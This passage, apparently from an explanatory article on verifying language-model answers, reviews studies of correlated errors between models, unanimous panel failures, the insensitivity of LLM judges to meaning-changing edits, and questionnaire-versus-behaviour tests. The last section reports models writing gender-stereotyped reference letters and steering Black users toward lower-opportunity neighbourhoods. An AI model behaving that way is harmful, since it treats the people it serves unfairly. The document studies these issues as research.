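| Wrong answers the second model repeats | Right answers given by both | Wrong answers given by both | Chance that a shared answer is right |
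|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 646 | 8 | 99% |
| 40% | 646 | 32 | 95% |
| 60% | 646 | 48 | 93% |
| 85% | 646 | 68 | 90% |

In the last row, the second model is as likely to repeat a wrong answer as a right one, so its agreement leaves the 90% from stability unchanged.

Two models can both be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore separates joint failure, the probability that both are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose at least one model is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 40 of them, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. Joint failure is then 0.40 and error agreement is 0.60. On the other 76 questions, the models' answers differ, which shows that at least one is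 wrong.

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that error agreement between pairs of models averaged 42% on one leaderboard and 60% on another, at least about double its baselines. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

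These figures are compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two models' self-consistent errors. Their figure also counts questions the second model answered correctly, which error agreement leaves out.

### Different families and different errors

People often choose a checking model from another developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. They call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then:

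false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of the false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of those claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this share only to 8.2%, but halving both models' error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it from 9.8% to 4.2%.

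Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, and found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, cross-family pairing lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, false agreement was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on verified claims is more useful than knowing who made the models.

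With three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose models A, B and C each get two of four questions wrong. If A is wrong on questions 1 and 2, B on 1 and 3, and C on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1. If C is instead wrong on 2 and 3, they never all fail on the same question. In both cases, each pair fails together on one question in four, so the correlation between every pair is zero.

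Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this kind of failure in 67 models from 21 providers. All of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no vote among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7% when they had to write their own answers, but on almost none in multiple-choice form. With four options and 67 models, at least one model will usually pick the right option, even if only by luck.

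Smaller panels can still be useful when they agree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper describes four of the six as genuine shared errors, one of which came from a common chemistry convention for reporting the enthalpy of formation. The six errors are 3% of all the science questions, but they would be about 6% of the unanimous answers if the panel had agreed on only half of those questions.

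Forecasts are harder to interpret because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation between errors is unavoidable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This gap suggests that the models' errors also have some other shared cause.

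Models can also agree closely with one another but less closely with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why pupils were failing in mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, but their consensus agreed with the human reference labels at a kappa of only 0.57, slightly below the best single model's 0.60.

### Other solution routes and tools

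The same model can sometimes check its answer by calculating it a second way. It might calculate 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, and then as 25 × 17 minus 17. Both give 408, and slips in the two calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. But if the model has misread the problem and should have divided, both methods give the same wrong answer.

A calculator removes the risk of an arithmetic slip but not of entering the wrong sum. A proof checker such as Lean can establish that every step of a proof follows, but a person or a model still has to translate the question correctly into Lean. A web search helps check a factual answer if it finds a source other than the one the model learned the answer from. Each tool rules out particular errors, so whoever runs the check has to ask which errors could affect both the model and the tool.

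### Edits that should change the answer

A paraphrase leaves the right answer unchanged, but a checker can also edit the question so that the right answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that judge text. It measures invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave a verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of important edits that change it.

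| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| High invariance | Valid | Insensitive: reliable, but measuring something else |
| Low invariance | Unstable: may change its verdict for any reason | Invalid |

Invariance alone cannot distinguish the two cases in the top row. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite scores.

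In the experiment, seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims in four domains went further than their evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

One family of models wrote the edits and a second screened them. Three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair was the edited version. Chen and colleagues dropped all edits that padded or elaborated a sentence because the labellers disagreed about them so much. This left 246 important edits and 96 harmless ones, which then went to judges from other model families.

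The judges gave graded scores. Chen and colleagues turned these into verdicts, choosing cut-offs so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
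| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the important changes. They noticed 38% of the edits that widened a claim but only 26% of those that strengthened it, and all seven judges noticed widening more often. They noticed the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, only 21% of the time.

The judges were somewhat sensitive to content, since they changed their verdicts almost six times as often after important edits as after harmless ones (0.319 compared with 0.055). A changed verdict is therefore good evidence of an important edit, but an unchanged verdict is only weak evidence of a harmless one. If half of all edits are important, an edit that leaves the verdict unchanged has a 58% chance of being harmless, only slightly above the 50% chance for any edit.

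Sensitivity also depends on the cut-offs. Accepting more false alarms would have let the judges detect more real changes, and a judge may detect a difference too small to change its verdict. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

For the South Pole question, a checker could change "first" to "second" and ask who led the second expedition to get there. The checker only needs to know that the two answers must differ. A model that answers "Scott" to both questions has made a mistake, even if it answered "Scott" to every paraphrase of the first. But a model that gets both answers wrong by swapping the two explorers still passes, because its answers differ.

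Gorbett and colleagues studied such swaps using pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and a checker can see this without knowing arithmetic. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The checker can be sure of only those 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models might accept "larger" and reject "smaller", which looks to the checker like a correct pair of answers.

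In the experiment, after a correction for a general tendency to say yes, both models accepted both claims in 30% to 78% of the false agreements between their text answers, depending on the dataset. Training can hide even these contradictions. Probes trained on both claims in each pair contradicted themselves less often, and more of their remaining errors were swaps.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

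An attitude such as sexism has no answer key, so Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in five separate runs per model. When the items were reworded, the share of unchanged answers ranged from 33% for Gemma 3 4B to 88% for Llama 3.3 70B, both on the racism scale. Jung and colleagues judged overall reliability to be moderate, partly because reversing the answer options changed many answers.

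For the behavioural test of sexism, 16 of the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women. Jung and colleagues counted words that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes, such as "talent" for men and "warm" for women. A score above 1 means the letters followed the stereotypes, and every model scored between 1.42 and 1.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism on the questionnaire but had the highest score in the letters.

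To test for racism, Jung and colleagues had models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in race. The score was the gap between white and Black users in the economic opportunity of the recommended neighbourhoods. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose with model size, from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Jung and colleagues noticed that larger models generally behaved worse but appeared less racist on the questionnaire. For sexism and racism, the negative correlations between questionnaire and behaviour ranged from weak to strong.

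For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported. Its judgements matched human labels in 88% of a sample of 100. The correlations between the values supported in the advice and the questionnaire scores were weakly positive or negative.

The questionnaires did correlate with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and endorsement of fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. Jung and colleagues count these results as convergent validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's matrix they are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. A general tendency to reject offensive statements could produce the correlation between the sexism and racism scores.

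In the published behaviour scores for the 16 models, the rank correlation between sexism in the letters and racism in the housing advice is only about 0.10, compared with 0.47 for the questionnaires. Both figures are imprecise with so few models, but a shared answering habit would produce a weaker correlation outside the questionnaires.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, 500 times each, and compared the answers with those of 248 people. The items asked how useful the recommendations were, how easy they were to use, and whether the respondent would buy from Amazon again. Answers to items on the same topic were correlated, and items on different topics were distinguishable, although Llama 2 fell short on some measures. Usefulness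 and ease of use explained 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's purchase intentions and 18% in GPT-3.5's, compared with 60% in people's.

Part of this consistency may come from the procedure. To get varied answers, Li and colleagues gave each run a random first answer and then showed the model all the earlier answers before each new question. A model that continues the pattern will look consistent even if the pattern began at random. The results also differed from those in people, where ease of use predicted purchase intentions more strongly than usefulness did (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness was the stronger predictor.

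All this evidence comes from answers to one questionnaire, so it cannot show whether the scores predict behaviour. Li and colleagues could test that by letting the same models shop for users and recording whether they return to Amazon.
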